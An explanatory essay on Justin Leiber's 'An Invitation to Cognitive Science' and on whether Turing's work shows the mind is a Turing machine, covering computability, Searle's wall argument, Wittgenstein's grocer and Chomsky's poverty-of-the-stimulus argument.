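# Justin Leiber's "An Invitation to Cognitive Science" and the computational view of mind

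## The book, its author and the idea that the mind computes

*An Invitation to Cognitive Science* (1991) is a short history of the scientific study of the mind by Justin Leiber (1938–2016), an American philosopher who also wrote science fiction. Cognitive science is the joint work of psychologists, linguists, philosophers, neuroscientists, anthropologists and researchers in artificial intelligence. Most of them start from the hypothesis, which Leiber shares, that the brain thinks by computing and that anything organised in the relevant way could do the same. Philosophers call this the computational theory of mind. Leiber traces it to the mathematician Alan Turing and, much more unusually, to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, whom most readers consider an opponent of any such theory.

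### Leiber's career

Leiber came to cognitive science through linguistics. The son of two Chicago writers, Fritz Leiber and Jonquil Stephens Leiber, he took a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Chicago in 1967 and a further degree at Oxford in 1972. His first book, *Noam Chomsky: A Philosophic Overview* (1975), was about the linguist who argued that children are born with part of their knowledge of grammar. Chomsky wrote to him on January 26, 1976, and the letter is in Leiber's papers at Houston. From 1976 to 1978 Leiber was a visiting scientist at MIT, where Chomsky taught. He published *Structuralism: Skepticism and Mind in the Psychological Sciences* in 1978, the year he became a full professor at the University of Houston. He taught there for many years and was professor emeritus at Florida State University when he died, according to Leiter Reports' *In Memoriam*.

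Leiber's fiction was closely related to his philosophy. He began his first novel, *Beyond Rejection* (1980), at MIT, and it opens with surgeons installing one person's mind in another's body. Two sequels and two sword-and-sorcery novels followed, and in between he published a dialogue, *Can Animals and Machines Be Persons?* (1986). In later articles he continued to write about the figures in the 1991 book. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists his papers on the Turing test, Wittgenstein's uses of language and Helen Keller, the deaf and blind author whose late entry into language he studied as a natural experiment.

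### A history, with two heroes

Leiber's book, published by Blackwell, runs to 167 pages, and the notes begin on page 154, so the eleven chapters are short. A synopsis on AbeBooks describes it as a history and introduction for non-specialists. Leiber called it "a narrative account of cognitive science in a look through its classical formulations". Readers who want a survey of experimental results may be looking for the MIT Press series of the same title, in which Leiber had no part. The first volume of that series, on language, was edited by Daniel Osherson and Howard Lasnik and came out in 1990, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Book Review Contents*. *The Cognitive Science of Language* (Gleitman and Liberman, 1995) introduced the volume's second edition.

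Leiber's story begins with the Greeks. K12savings' *An Invitation to Cognitive Science* gives the second chapter's subtitle as "Plato's Problem, Aristotle's Turf-wars, Descartes' Solution". "Plato's problem" is Chomsky's name for the puzzle of how people come to know so much from so little experience. In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, a slave boy who has never studied geometry works out, under questioning, how to double the area of a square, and Socrates concludes that the boy's soul already had the knowledge. Two thousand years later, Descartes treated the body as a machine and the mind as an immaterial thing that acts on it through the pineal gland in the brain.

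The third chapter covers people who rejected the immaterial part of a human being or made it seem unnecessary. The physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie argued in the 1740s that a human being is entirely a machine. Mary Shelley's Frankenstein assembles a creature that thinks and talks. Charles Babbage designed, but never finished, engines that would calculate by turning gears. Bertrand Russell belongs in this group because his work made it possible to imagine an engine for reasoning, as Babbage had planned one for arithmetic. Russell and Alfred North Whitehead set out to derive mathematics from logic in a strict notation. A proof in such a notation is a list of formulas in which each line follows from earlier ones by a stated rule, so someone can check it just by comparing the shapes of the symbols.

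Most of the rest of the book is about Turing and Wittgenstein. Page references in *Turing, Wittgenstein and the Science of the Mind*, a long critical notice by Diane Proudfoot and Jack Copeland, show how Leiber arranged it. The fourth chapter covers Turing's abstract machines of 1936, and much of the fifth and sixth covers Wittgenstein's attack on older pictures of the mind. The seventh has both men's names in its title. The ninth, the longest at 22 pages, is about the imitation game, Turing's 1950 test in which a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation. Leiber then turns to Chomsky's subject, language and how children acquire it, and ends with six pages on consciousness.

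Histories of the field usually start much later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Science* puts the turning point around 1956. George Miller was arguing then that short-term memory holds about seven items and that people get round the limit by recoding what they hear into larger chunks. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were founding artificial intelligence, and Chomsky was replacing the idea of language as a learned habit with that of a mental grammar made of rules. By that date both of Leiber's heroes were dead, Wittgenstein in 1951 and Turing in 1954. His choice of them implies that the ideas came before the science. But a book of this length that spends so many pages on philosophers and one mathematician has little room for the experiments by which the computational theory must be judged.

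### Different materials, and two paradigms

The publisher's description of *An Invitation to Cognitive Science*, which Fantastic Fiction reproduces, gives the field's working assumption as "whatever the human brain does might well be done with different materials". Adding machines are a simple example. Engineers have built them from gears, relays, valves and silicon, and all of them add seven and five to get twelve. Each is an adding machine because of how its states follow one another, whatever its parts are made of. The same may be true of remembering a face or understanding a sentence.

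This assumption alone, though, is weaker than the computational theory. Surgeons can replace a failing heart with a plastic and metal pump, but nobody concludes that pumping blood is computing. Leiber also needs the premise that the brain computes when it thinks.

Leiber presents the adoption of that premise as a change of paradigm, a word the historian Thomas Kuhn had made popular for the shared framework within which a science works. As Proudfoot and Copeland report it, the "old paradigm" holds that people are embodied souls who know about themselves by introspection, directly and completely. The "new paradigm" holds that people are machines, open to ordinary scientific study and in principle to duplication in an artefact, and that finding out what goes on in their minds takes detailed empirical work. Leiber credits Wittgenstein with demolishing the old paradigm and Turing with supplying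 the new one.

A person could give up the soul and still trust introspection, so the two halves of the contrast are separable. The evidence against introspection is plainer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, any speaker of English can tell that "She hit the ball" is grammatical and "She the hit ball" is not, yet few could state the rule they are using, and introspection doesn't reveal it. Behaviourism, the school that dominated North American psychology until the 1950s, fits neither of Leiber's paradigms. Behaviourists such as J. B. Watson rejected souls and introspection, but they also rejected talk of mental representations and studied only the relation between stimulus and response. The failure of the old paradigm is therefore not enough to establish the new one, which has to be supported by what computation is and what it can do.

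### Algorithms and Turing machines

An algorithm is a finite list of steps that leads to a specified result and can be followed without insight. Proudfoot and Copeland give three conditions: no step requires ingenuity, it is just as clear what to do after each step, and the procedure reaches its result after finitely many steps if followed without error. Long division is an algorithm, and a child who has no idea why it works can still get the right answer. "Look for a promising line of attack" can't be a step in an algorithm, because following it takes insight.

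Turing wanted an exact version of this notion in 1936 because he was trying to settle whether a mechanical procedure could decide which formulas of logic are provable. He started from a clerk doing sums on squared paper and reduced the job to its simplest steps. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a fixed table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next.

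Here is a complete machine with two states. It starts in state A on a blank tape.

| State | Symbol scanned | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | blank | 0 | right | B |
| B | blank | 1 | right | A |

The machine writes 0, moves right and enters state B. There it writes 1, moves right and goes back to state A, and it carries on like this for ever. With a point in front, the tape reads 0.010101... In binary notation the places after the point are worth a half, a quarter, an eighth, a sixteenth and so on, and the 1s fall on every second place, so the number is

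1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ...

Call this sum *x*. Multiplying a binary number by four moves the point two places to the right, which gives 1.010101..., or 1 + *x*. Hence 4*x* = 1 + *x*, and *x* is one third. (Turing's own first example in the 1936 paper prints the same digits. It has four states, because it leaves every other square blank.)

This machine never stops, but it computes any particular digit of one third in a finite number of steps, so it still meets the rule that an algorithm must finish. The thousandth digit, for example, is on the tape after a thousand steps.

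The example explains one of Leiber's odder remarks. He says that Turing turned numbers, among other things, into machines, and that numbers are really just kinds of machines. Proudfoot and Copeland explain that a number can be identified with the standard Turing machine that prints it. One third, which has infinitely many digits in binary, becomes a table with two lines. Endlessly many machines print the same digits, some after pointless detours, so somebody has to choose one as the standard machine for each number. The remark applies only to numbers whose digits some machine can print. Pi is one of these, but Turing proved in the same paper that there are other numbers whose digits no machine can print.

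The table doesn't specify a material such as ink, brass or nerve cells. Anything that passes through two states in the right order and leaves two distinguishable marks is this machine, which is how Turing's work connects to the assumption about different materials.

### From machines to minds

Two further ideas of Turing's matter to Leiber's case. One is the universal machine, which reads a coded copy of another machine's table from its tape and does whatever that machine would do. Given the two lines above, it looks up the current state, prints the digit, notes the next state and begins again. A modern computer running a program does much the same, with a limited memory in place of the endless tape. The universal machine is attractive for a theory of mind because one device with a fixed construction can do any number of different tasks.

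The other idea is the Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, which claims that a Turing machine can calculate whatever an algorithm can. No one can strictly prove it, because "algorithm" is an informal notion and the Turing machine an exact one, but the definitions that logicians proposed, including Church's, all turned out to cover the same calculations. A brain takes in sights, sounds and touches all at once, while a Turing machine scans one square at a time. Leiber addresses this difference on page 55, where he says that Turing showed how to reduce many channels of input to one much longer channel. For instance, a machine with one tape can do anything a machine with two tapes can, by storing the two sets of symbols in alternate squares. The one-tape machine takes longer, but Turing's definition sets no limit on time.

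The computational theory of mind applies all this to the brain. It holds that there is an algorithm that yields the brain's output from its input and present state, and that the brain actually carries out an algorithm. The first claim can be true without the second. An astronomer can calculate a planet's path, but, as Proudfoot and Copeland point out, nobody supposes that the planet calculates where to go next.

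A computing brain also needs something to compute with. A Turing machine uses the marks on its tape, and a thinker uses internal representations, which are states inside the thinker that stand for something and play a part in its processing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists propositions, rules, concepts, images and analogies among the representations that theorists have proposed, and deduction, search, matching and rotation among the procedures that work on them. On this view, someone who imagines turning a sofa to see whether it will go through a door is applying a rotation procedure to an image. The theory doesn't require the procedure to resemble a line-by-line program, and it extends to connectionism, which models thought with networks of simple neuron-like units whose behaviour is shaped by training. It is harder to explain why a state in the head stands for a sofa at all,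 because the digits on the tape stand for one third only when people read them as binary, and no one inside the head reads its states.

A short notice on PhilArchive, *An Invitation to Cognitive Science [Book Review]*, raises a doubt about the whole approach. The reviewer enjoyed the book's anecdotes and found its pairing of Wittgenstein with Turing fresh, but the pairing led the reviewer to ask how much of our understanding is insight and how much is invention: "Is the computer really a mirror, or is it only a mold?" If it is a mirror, then states, rules and symbols describe a structure that thinking had before anyone built a computer. If it is a mold, people used to formal systems are making themselves resemble those systems. La Mettrie had earlier compared people with clockwork, a technology of his own time.

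A computational description that would fit any behaviour would be poor evidence about minds. Particular computational models can be tested against human performance. Psychologists record which mistakes people make in deductive reasoning and how fast they work with mental images, and a program that gets the right answers without reproducing those errors and timings has failed as a model of human thinking. The general hypothesis that the mind computes is much harder to test this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls it an empirical conjecture that might be wrong, whereas Leiber, as Proudfoot and Copeland read him, treats it as following from Turing's mathematics.

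## Does Turing's work show that the mind is a Turing machine?

Leiber argues that it does in two passages, on pages 57 and 100 of his book, which Proudfoot and Copeland reproduce. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A Turing machine can carry out any formal procedure.
2. Nervous systems, natural languages and minds are determinate structures, so a Turing machine can do the same for them.
3. Some Turing machine therefore gives the computational specification of your mind or brain.
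4. In principle you are that machine, though your brain does the work with parallel processes and layers of shortcuts.

The shortcuts are not a problem, since a machine with one tape can do the same work as many channels, only more slowly. The weak point is the second step. Proudfoot and Copeland, writing in the early 1990s, object that the Church–Turing thesis covers only systems whose behaviour an algorithm can calculate. The thesis doesn't settle whether a brain is such a system, which depends on facts about brains.

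They think the mistake is common. Allen Newell argued in 1980 that a universal computer can become intelligent because it can become any other system. He took for granted that an algorithm can calculate whatever an intelligent system does. Even opponents of the computational theory make this mistake. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, John Searle rejects the theory but accepts that a digital computer can simulate the brain, which he says "follows trivially" from Church's thesis.

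Turing's 1936 analysis was about people. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), Copeland's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that "computer" then meant a clerk who calculated, and Turing started from such a clerk. He assumed that the clerk recognises finitely many symbols, sees a limited number of squares at once and passes through finitely many relevant states of mind. Wittgenstein, Leiber's other hero, wrote of Turing machines in 1947, "These machines are humans who calculate." The rival definitions of computability that turned out to agree all defined rote calculation, so their agreement is good evidence about what clerks can compute but poor evidence about what every possible machine can. Neurons don't follow written instructions, and they may not share the clerk's limits.

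### What no Turing machine can do

This gap would hardly matter if every definite pattern of behaviour were computable. Turing proved that some patterns aren't, by a diagonal argument. Imagine a list of every endless sequence of 0s and 1s that some Turing machine prints. There is such a list, because each machine has a finite table of rules and finite tables can stand in order, shortest first. It might begin like this:

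| | 1st digit | 2nd digit | 3rd digit | 4th digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 | **0** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sequence 2 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| Sequence 3 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| Sequence 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **0** |

The digits down the diagonal are 0, 1, 0, 0, and swapping 0s and 1s gives 1, 0, 1, 1. Continuing this way forever produces a new sequence that differs from sequence 1 in the first place, from sequence 2 in the second place, and so on down the list. The new sequence is therefore not on the list, so no Turing machine prints it, although each of its digits has a definite value.

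No machine can carry out that procedure, because drawing up the list means leaving out the machines that print a few digits and then no more, and no algorithm can pick out all of those.

The halting problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to Martin Davis in the 1950s, not Turing, is a simpler version of the same difficulty. Suppose an algorithm could determine whether any given Turing machine ever halts. Then a machine D could use it to work through all the tables in order, including those of machines that stop printing. At the *n*th table, D finds out whether that machine ever prints an *n*th digit. (The algorithm can settle this because D can alter the table so that the machine halts when it prints that digit and otherwise runs forever.) If the machine does print an *n*th digit, D prints the opposite digit. If it doesn't, D prints 0. D therefore prints an endless sequence, and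 its own table is also in the list, say at number *k*. At the *k*th place, D would have to print the opposite of what it prints, which is impossible, so no such algorithm exists.

A weaker kind of algorithm might still be available. A semi-decision procedure for a set answers yes for every member and never for a non-member, but it may run for ever on a non-member without answering. The machines that halt have one: run the machine, and answer yes if it stops. The machines that never halt have none. If they had, someone could run the two procedures side by side on any machine, one of them would eventually answer, and the halting problem would have a solution after all. (Proudfoot and Copeland's own example is the set of computable sequences, which is more awkward, because nobody can feed an infinite sequence into an algorithm whole.)

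To apply this to the brain, they consider the set of all true sentences of the form "given this input in this state, the brain produces that output and enters that state". An algorithm that calculated the brain's behaviour would supply a semi-decision procedure for this set, which would run the algorithm on the input and state and answer yes if the result matched. So if the set has no semi-decision procedure, no algorithm calculates the brain's behaviour. The same would be true of an organ that responded to the number *n* exactly when the *n*th Turing machine never halts, and such an organ is logically possible.

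Their more brain-like example is a network in which a neuron fires only if all relationships of a certain sort among the neurons in its cluster meet some condition. Such a rule has to be stated in second-order logic, which can refer to "all relationships", and there is no semi-decision procedure for the valid sentences of that logic. They admit that nobody knows whether real neural tissue could work this way. Even if it could, the network would be uncomputable only if the cluster were infinite or the condition were itself uncomputable. Ten neurons make 100 ordered pairs and so 2^100 possible two-place relationships, a huge but finite number, and an algorithm could check them all.

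The Stanford Encyclopedia has a cleaner case, the accelerating Turing machine. It takes one moment over its first step, half a moment over the second, a quarter over the third, and so on, and since

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 2

it completes infinitely many steps in two moments. To find out whether another machine halts, it writes 0 on a chosen square and then simulates that machine, going back to change the 0 to 1 only if the machine halts. After two moments the square holds the right answer. No one knows how to build such a thing, but the description is coherent, so the idea of a machine doesn't by itself contain the limits of a Turing machine.

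### Determinate, finite and physical

Leiber limited his claim to minds "in so far as these are determinate structures". If "determinate" means that the brain has definite states and obeys definite laws, the premise is plausible, but the flipped diagonal is just as definite and no Turing machine can print it. If it means that an algorithm can calculate what the brain does, the argument is valid but assumes what it was meant to prove. Leiber knew of Turing's negative results by 2006 at the latest. In *Turing's golden*, published that year, he counted the proof that arithmetic contains undecidable formulas among Turing's achievements, and argued that these achievements form a coherent whole.

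A defender could also argue that brains are finite, and that any finite set has a decision procedure because an algorithm can look up each answer in a complete table. Proudfoot and Copeland reply that although a brain receives finitely many inputs in its life, the inputs it might have received may be endless, as English sentences are. The same goes for its states, since the voltage across a cell membrane takes finitely many values in a lifetime, out of indefinitely many possible ones. This reply shows only that the set may be infinite. If noise swamps tiny differences in voltage, the number of differences that matter to the brain could well be finite. But even then the defender's argument would establish very little, since a look-up table exists for any finite device and doesn't explain how the device works.

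Perhaps approximation would be enough. Proudfoot and Copeland, following Rose and Ullian (1963), say that an algorithm approximates a system if the proportion of its descriptions that are wrong eventually stays below a set figure. They say we can only hope that the brain can be approximated in this way, because uncountably many functions cannot be. This fairly answers anyone who thinks approximation is always possible, but it gives no reason to expect that brains are among the exceptions.

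The best repair replaces the Church–Turing thesis with a claim about physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. He pointed out that a Turing machine can't do this for a system whose states vary continuously, so he introduced the universal quantum computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a weaker version: a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. If that is true and the brain is a finite physical system, then a Turing machine can simulate the brain as closely as anyone likes.

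Like Proudfoot and Copeland three decades earlier, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, conclude that the argument relies mainly on the physical thesis. They adopt Gualtiero Piccinini's name, the "Church-Turing fallacy", for inferring the computational theory of mind directly from the mathematical thesis. Not everyone accepts the physical version either. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) sets out the argument from Deutsch's principle to brain simulation and rejects it.

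The Stanford Encyclopedia calls it an open question whether the physical thesis is true. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a wave obeying the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation can start from computable conditions and behave in a way no Turing machine can simulate, but nobody knows whether those starting conditions can occur. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) adds that there is a separate thesis for each physical theory, and that some may be true and others false. For Leiber's purposes, the relevant thesis is the one about the physics that brains use.

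Here the evidence favours him. According to Chandaria and colleagues, the mainstream view treats the brain as a classical system that standard numerical methods can in principle simulate. This view rests partly on Max Tegmark's calculation that quantum states in the brain lose coherence within 10^-13 to 10^-20 seconds, whereas neural events take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. Roger Penrose disagrees and suspects that consciousness depends on uncomputable physics. Hava Siegelmann has shown that networks whose connection strengths are arbitrary real numbers could in principle compute more than Turing machines can, but a noisy neuron is unlikely to hold a number to infinitely many digits. As *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) points out, nobody has shown that any proposed device for going beyond Turing machines could physically be built.

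*On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) defends a strong reading of the Church–Turing thesis against Copeland, partly on the ground that the thesis concerns only digital computing, so analogue machines can't refute it. This may save the thesis, but it doesn't help Leiber, because a thesis about only digital systems implies nothing about a brain that isn't digital. His third step is probably true, but the reasons for thinking so come from physics and neuroscience, and they apply equally well to other organs, such as the kidneys.

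### Simulating a brain and being a computer

Even a perfect simulation of your brain wouldn't show that you are a Turing machine, any more than an astronomer's calculation shows that a planet runs a program. Searle illustrates this with the weather and the pattern of airline flights over Latin America, both of which computers simulate.

Searle thinks the theory's further claim, that the brain itself carries out an algorithm, is empty. He argues that, on the textbook definition, an object computes if someone can assign 0s and 1s to its states so that they follow the steps of a program. But a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them will match the steps of WordStar, a word processor of the time. By that definition, the wall is running WordStar, and a big enough wall is running whatever program the brain runs. Searle concedes that a stricter definition could probably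 exclude walls. His deeper objection is that a physical state is a symbol only for an observer who treats it as one, so nobody could discover that the brain is a computer in the way people discovered that the heart is a pump.

Copeland (1996), in *What is computation?*, answers that some ways of assigning the labels are illegitimate. Scheutz (1998), in *Do Walls Compute After All?*, explains that the trick with the wall works by recording the contents of a real computer's registers while it runs WordStar and then labelling successive states of the wall to match, so the real computer has done all the computing. Copeland therefore sets two conditions: nobody may draw up the labels after the event, and the labelled object must behave correctly in situations that didn't arise. If the user had pressed a different key, a computer running WordStar would have shown a different letter, but the wall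 would have gone through the same states. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) makes the second point with multiplication. A device that multiplies must give the right product for every pair of numbers, so matching 3 × 3 = 9 once is not enough.

Scheutz doubts that the two conditions are sufficient. He builds on a proof by Hilary Putnam that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and no tape. Scheutz treats the surface of an object as its input and the inside as its state. Putnam assumes that the surface is never in exactly the same condition twice, which lets Scheutz label the states one after another so that each transition is correct. He argues that this scheme satisfies both conditions. He concludes that we still lack an adequate account of what it is to run a program, not that Searle was right.

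*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) revives the charge with the example of an electronic gate whose output is at five volts only when both inputs are. If five volts means "true", it is an AND gate, since the output is true only when both inputs are true. If zero volts means "true", the same gate is an OR gate, since the output is true when either input is. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) grants that labels people assign from outside depend on an observer, but argues that systems have a computational structure in themselves.

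The gate supports that distinction. Relabelling the voltages changes the name of the operation, but the output voltage still depends on the input voltages in the same way, and engineers can test this by changing the inputs. A wall has no comparable structure unless someone chooses the labels to create one. What the states stand for may still depend on more than the structure, so Searle's objection keeps some force against a theory that relies on internal representations. It is much weaker against the bare claim that the brain runs an algorithm. But if that claim is not trivial, it could turn out to be false. Colombo and Piccinini (2023), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, hold that the theory still has to accommodate, among other things, how the brain works, consciousness, and the limits on what a thinker can compute in a reasonable time.

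### Turing's unorganised machines

Turing believed that the brain computes, but he offered this as a conjecture about the cortex, with reasons from biology. His 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery" describes what he called unorganised machines, which are networks of simple two-state units connected largely at random and kept in step by a clock. He thought that suitable interference from outside, which he compared to education, would organise such a network to do a required job. He suggested that an infant's cortex starts out as an unorganised machine. He liked this idea because it fitted what he knew of evolution and genetics, since heredity would not have to specify every connection.

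This was an early form of connectionism, a year before Donald Hebb's *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), which is often credited with the idea that training can organise a random network. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the best-known early trainable network, the perceptron, seems not to have heard of Turing's networks. Proudfoot and Copeland praise Leiber for drawing attention to the 1948 work when histories of the field had missed it, but correct his suggestion that Turing's networks had weighted connections, as most modern ones do. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another, and training usually works by adjusting the weights. Turing seems never to have considered weighted connections, and his networks store what they learn in a different way. Leiber also makes smaller mistakes. He gives Turing a major part in building the wartime computer Colossus, credits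 him with naming the ACE computer and describing the smallest possible universal machine, and misstates the title of Turing's 1950 article.

Turing claimed too much for these networks when he said that those of one kind, his B-type machines, would do any required job given enough units and time. Compucology's *Copeland and Proudfoot miss the mark* notes that Copeland and Proudfoot themselves recognised a limit on what these networks can do, and it describes a change to the connections that lets a trainable network perform all logical operations. Turing was unlikely to discover the limit by experiment, because he had only pencil and paper. He planned to simulate the networks on electronic computers once these were running, with a teaching policy as part of the program. He would leave the system alone for a good while, then break in like a school inspector to check its progress.

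## Language: Wittgenstein's language-games and Chomsky's innate grammar

Turing's school inspector would check only whether the network gave the right answers. The question of whether right answers amount to understanding occupied Wittgenstein for much of his later life, and Leiber thinks Wittgenstein's answer prepares the way for a computational theory of mind. According to Proudfoot and Copeland, Leiber relies on Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its role in a language-game, a practice such as ordering goods in which the word has a use.

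### Five red apples

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) opens with a view of language that he found in Augustine: each word stands for an object, and children learn words by learning which object goes with which. Wittgenstein's counterexample is a grocer who receives an order for "five red apples" and does the following:

1. He opens the drawer marked "apples".
2. He finds the word "red" in a colour chart and looks at the sample beside it.
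3. He says the next number word, starting with "one".
4. He takes out an apple of the same colour as the sample.
5. If the last number he said was "five", he stops. Otherwise he goes back to step 3.

The word "five" determines when the grocer stops counting, and anyone who knows that knows what the word means in this game. It does not stand for any object in the shop. In *On what sort of speech act Wittgenstein's investigations is* (1997), Leiber called the order Wittgenstein's paradigm example of doing something by uttering a short phrase.

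The 1991 book treats the list as something close to a program. According to Proudfoot and Copeland, Leiber takes the meaning of each word to be its place in a formal procedure, and the grocer's understanding to be his mastery of the simpler skills of fetching and matching. A computer could carry out the same procedure, so Leiber concludes that Wittgenstein anticipated the computational theory.

### Would a machine grocer understand the order?

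Proudfoot and Copeland reply that Leiber has to show that the grocer's steps are algorithmic, that the same is true of other language-games, and that Wittgenstein would have agreed that a machine simulating the grocer understood the order.

A procedure can have clear steps for a person without being an algorithm. Matching an apple to a colour sample is a single step for Wittgenstein's grocer, but apples are streaked and the light changes, so a programmer would have to break the matching down into operations that need no judgement. Wittgenstein doesn't do this, and when he asks how the grocer knows where to look up "red", he answers only that explanations come to an end somewhere. Engineers could supply the operations for this order with a camera, a colour threshold and a counter, but Leiber's argument requires such operations to be part of Wittgenstein's account of meaning.

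Other language-games are less like a program. Wittgenstein's own list includes making a joke, thanking, cursing and praying, which people do without a chart. Leiber answers that human beings have a natural history of formalising. Proudfoot and Copeland accept only that people teach and check skills step by step. A driving instructor may divide a left turn into mirror, signal and brake, but an experienced driver doesn't necessarily run through that list. Language models now make jokes and write thank-you letters by running an algorithm. Machines can therefore play more of these games than Leiber could have shown in 1991, but it doesn't follow that people play them the same way.

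Even a complete simulation would probably not have persuaded Wittgenstein, because he distinguished following a rule from merely acting in accordance with it. Suppose that two people receive the order and fetch the right apples with the same movements, but one understands the order and the other knows no English and is copying a grocer he once watched. Understanding therefore can't consist in the movements. On Wittgenstein's account, as Proudfoot and Copeland set it out, a person follows a rule only if she belongs to a society with a custom of following rules, acts as she does because other people have trained her in what is correct, and judges her own actions and theirs as right or wrong. The list of steps includes none of these conditions. Leiber himself mentions in his 1997 paper that such utterances need appropriate circumstances, proper qualifications and intent.

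Computationalists draw a similar distinction between planets and computers, but they locate the difference in what goes on inside the system, whereas Wittgenstein locates it largely in training and custom. A machine might conceivably meet his conditions by living among people and exchanging corrections with them, but then its program alone would not make it a rule-follower.

### The regress of inner symbols

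Wittgenstein's best-known argument against the idea that the grocer who understands has the rule in his head and the imitator doesn't is about a pupil learning to add two. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008 and 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. What he wrote up to 1000 fits both "add two" and "add two up to 1000 and four after that". A formula in his head wouldn't settle which rule he was following, because he could misapply the formula too.

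The regress objection extends this point to words. If the grocer understands "red" by translating it into an internal representation, we still need to explain how he understands the representation. If he translates it again, the problem returns. Seventeenth-century philosophers stopped at a mental image, which they thought had its meaning because it looked like the thing. But a photograph of one twin looks just as much like the other, even though it is a photograph of only one of them.

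Cognitive scientists usually stop the regress by saying that a representation gets its meaning from its function in the thinker's processing. Proudfoot and Copeland think this leads to a dilemma. If having a function is enough for meaning, the word "red" already has a function in the shop, and an inner symbol adds nothing. If it isn't enough, the inner symbol has no meaning either.

The computationalist's best reply is that nobody has to understand the inner symbol. When the machine that prints one third scans a blank square in state A, it writes 0 and moves right, without first interpreting the blank. The explanation ends in physical operations, so there is no regress. Inner symbols aren't redundant either, because they could explain how this particular grocer finds the drawer, why a long order slows him down and which mistakes he makes when he is tired, none of which the word's role in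 the shop explains.

This reply is convincing as long as the theory is about performance, but it doesn't explain why a state of the grocer's brain concerns apples and not something else. To explain that, a computationalist may have to mention the apples, the shop and the other people in it, and so concede much of Wittgenstein's point.

### Wittgenstein as a cognitive scientist

Leiber knew that Wittgenstein offered no theory of the brain, and attributed this to a lack of interest. On his reading, Wittgenstein showed how puzzling everyday understanding is, remarked that this is simply how people are, and left the causes for scientists to find. This reading has some support. Wittgenstein had been an engineer, and he once ran experiments on musical perception in the Cambridge psychology laboratory. He also wrote a remark comparing the concepts of psychology and the exact sciences with those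 of medicine and of old women who nurse the sick. The remark can be read to mean that science has better concepts of the mind than everyday speech does, but Proudfoot and Copeland think he meant that everyday concepts aren't a theory at all.

They have the better case about what Wittgenstein believed. He argued repeatedly that inner processes, whether in a soul or a brain, don't explain what understanding is. He thought traditional problems about the mind, such as "What is the mind?", arise when philosophers confuse one language-game with another, and that only a clearer description of the games can remove them. If ordinary talk of seeing and thinking was never a theory, no discovery about neurons can refute it.

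This defeats Leiber's claim that Wittgenstein was committed to a science of the mind, but it only limits the use that scientists can make of Wittgenstein. Proudfoot and Copeland allow that neuroscience may explain what enables people to learn and play language-games, and a computational theory could be part of that explanation. Leiber goes further and tells his readers that they *are* Turing machines, and he can't claim Wittgenstein's support for that. A reader who rejects Wittgenstein's view of philosophy can still argue on other grounds that people are Turing machines.

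### Learning to ask a question

The pupil who goes wrong at 1000 also illustrates a problem about learning, since any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. Proudfoot and Copeland report that Leiber, in a note on page 160, credited Wittgenstein with anticipating Chomsky's poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. It holds that children know more of their language than they could learn from the speech they hear, so part of that knowledge must be innate.

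Chomsky (1980), in *Initial States and Steady States*, illustrated it with the simplest example he could think of. A child who hears "The man is tall" and "Is the man tall?" could explain the pair by either of two rules:

- Move the leftmost "is" to the front.
- Move the "is" that follows the subject to the front.

The rules give different results for "The man who is tall is sad". Moving the leftmost "is" produces "Is the man who tall is sad?", while moving the one after the subject produces "Is the man who is tall sad?" Chomsky argued that a scientist from Mars would try the leftmost rule first, because it requires only the order of the words. To apply the other rule, a learner has to recognise "the man who is tall" as a unit, and nothing in the sound marks it as one. Yet he said children never make the mistake that the leftmost rule produces, although they rarely hear a sentence that would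 show the rule is wrong. He concluded that their initial state, before any experience, favours rules that depend on structure.

The evidence is a little less clear than this. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which children applied the structural rule consistently from about four and a half, by which age they have heard a great deal of speech. In the paper's own analysis of text resembling what children hear, 0.22% of sentences could decide between the rules. At ten words a sentence, that makes about 2,200 examples in ten million words. Related constructions may provide indirect evidence too. Chomsky therefore also needs the premise that no general learning method could find the right rule from this evidence, and he admitted that nobody can show that such methods don't exist.

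### Why a grammar looks like a computation

Chomsky's own account of what children know suits the computational theory well. A generative grammar is a finite set of explicit rules that specifies all the sentences of a language and their structure. A tiny one might have two rules, in which S stands for "sentence":

S → Ann sleeps

S → Ralph thinks that S

Applying the second rule twice and then the first gives "Ralph thinks that Ralph thinks that Ann sleeps". The second rule can be repeated any number of times, so there is no longest sentence. A critical essay in the journal Inference connects this with the work of Church, Gödel, Post and Turing, whose mathematics made it possible to say how a finite brain could encompass infinitely many sentences.

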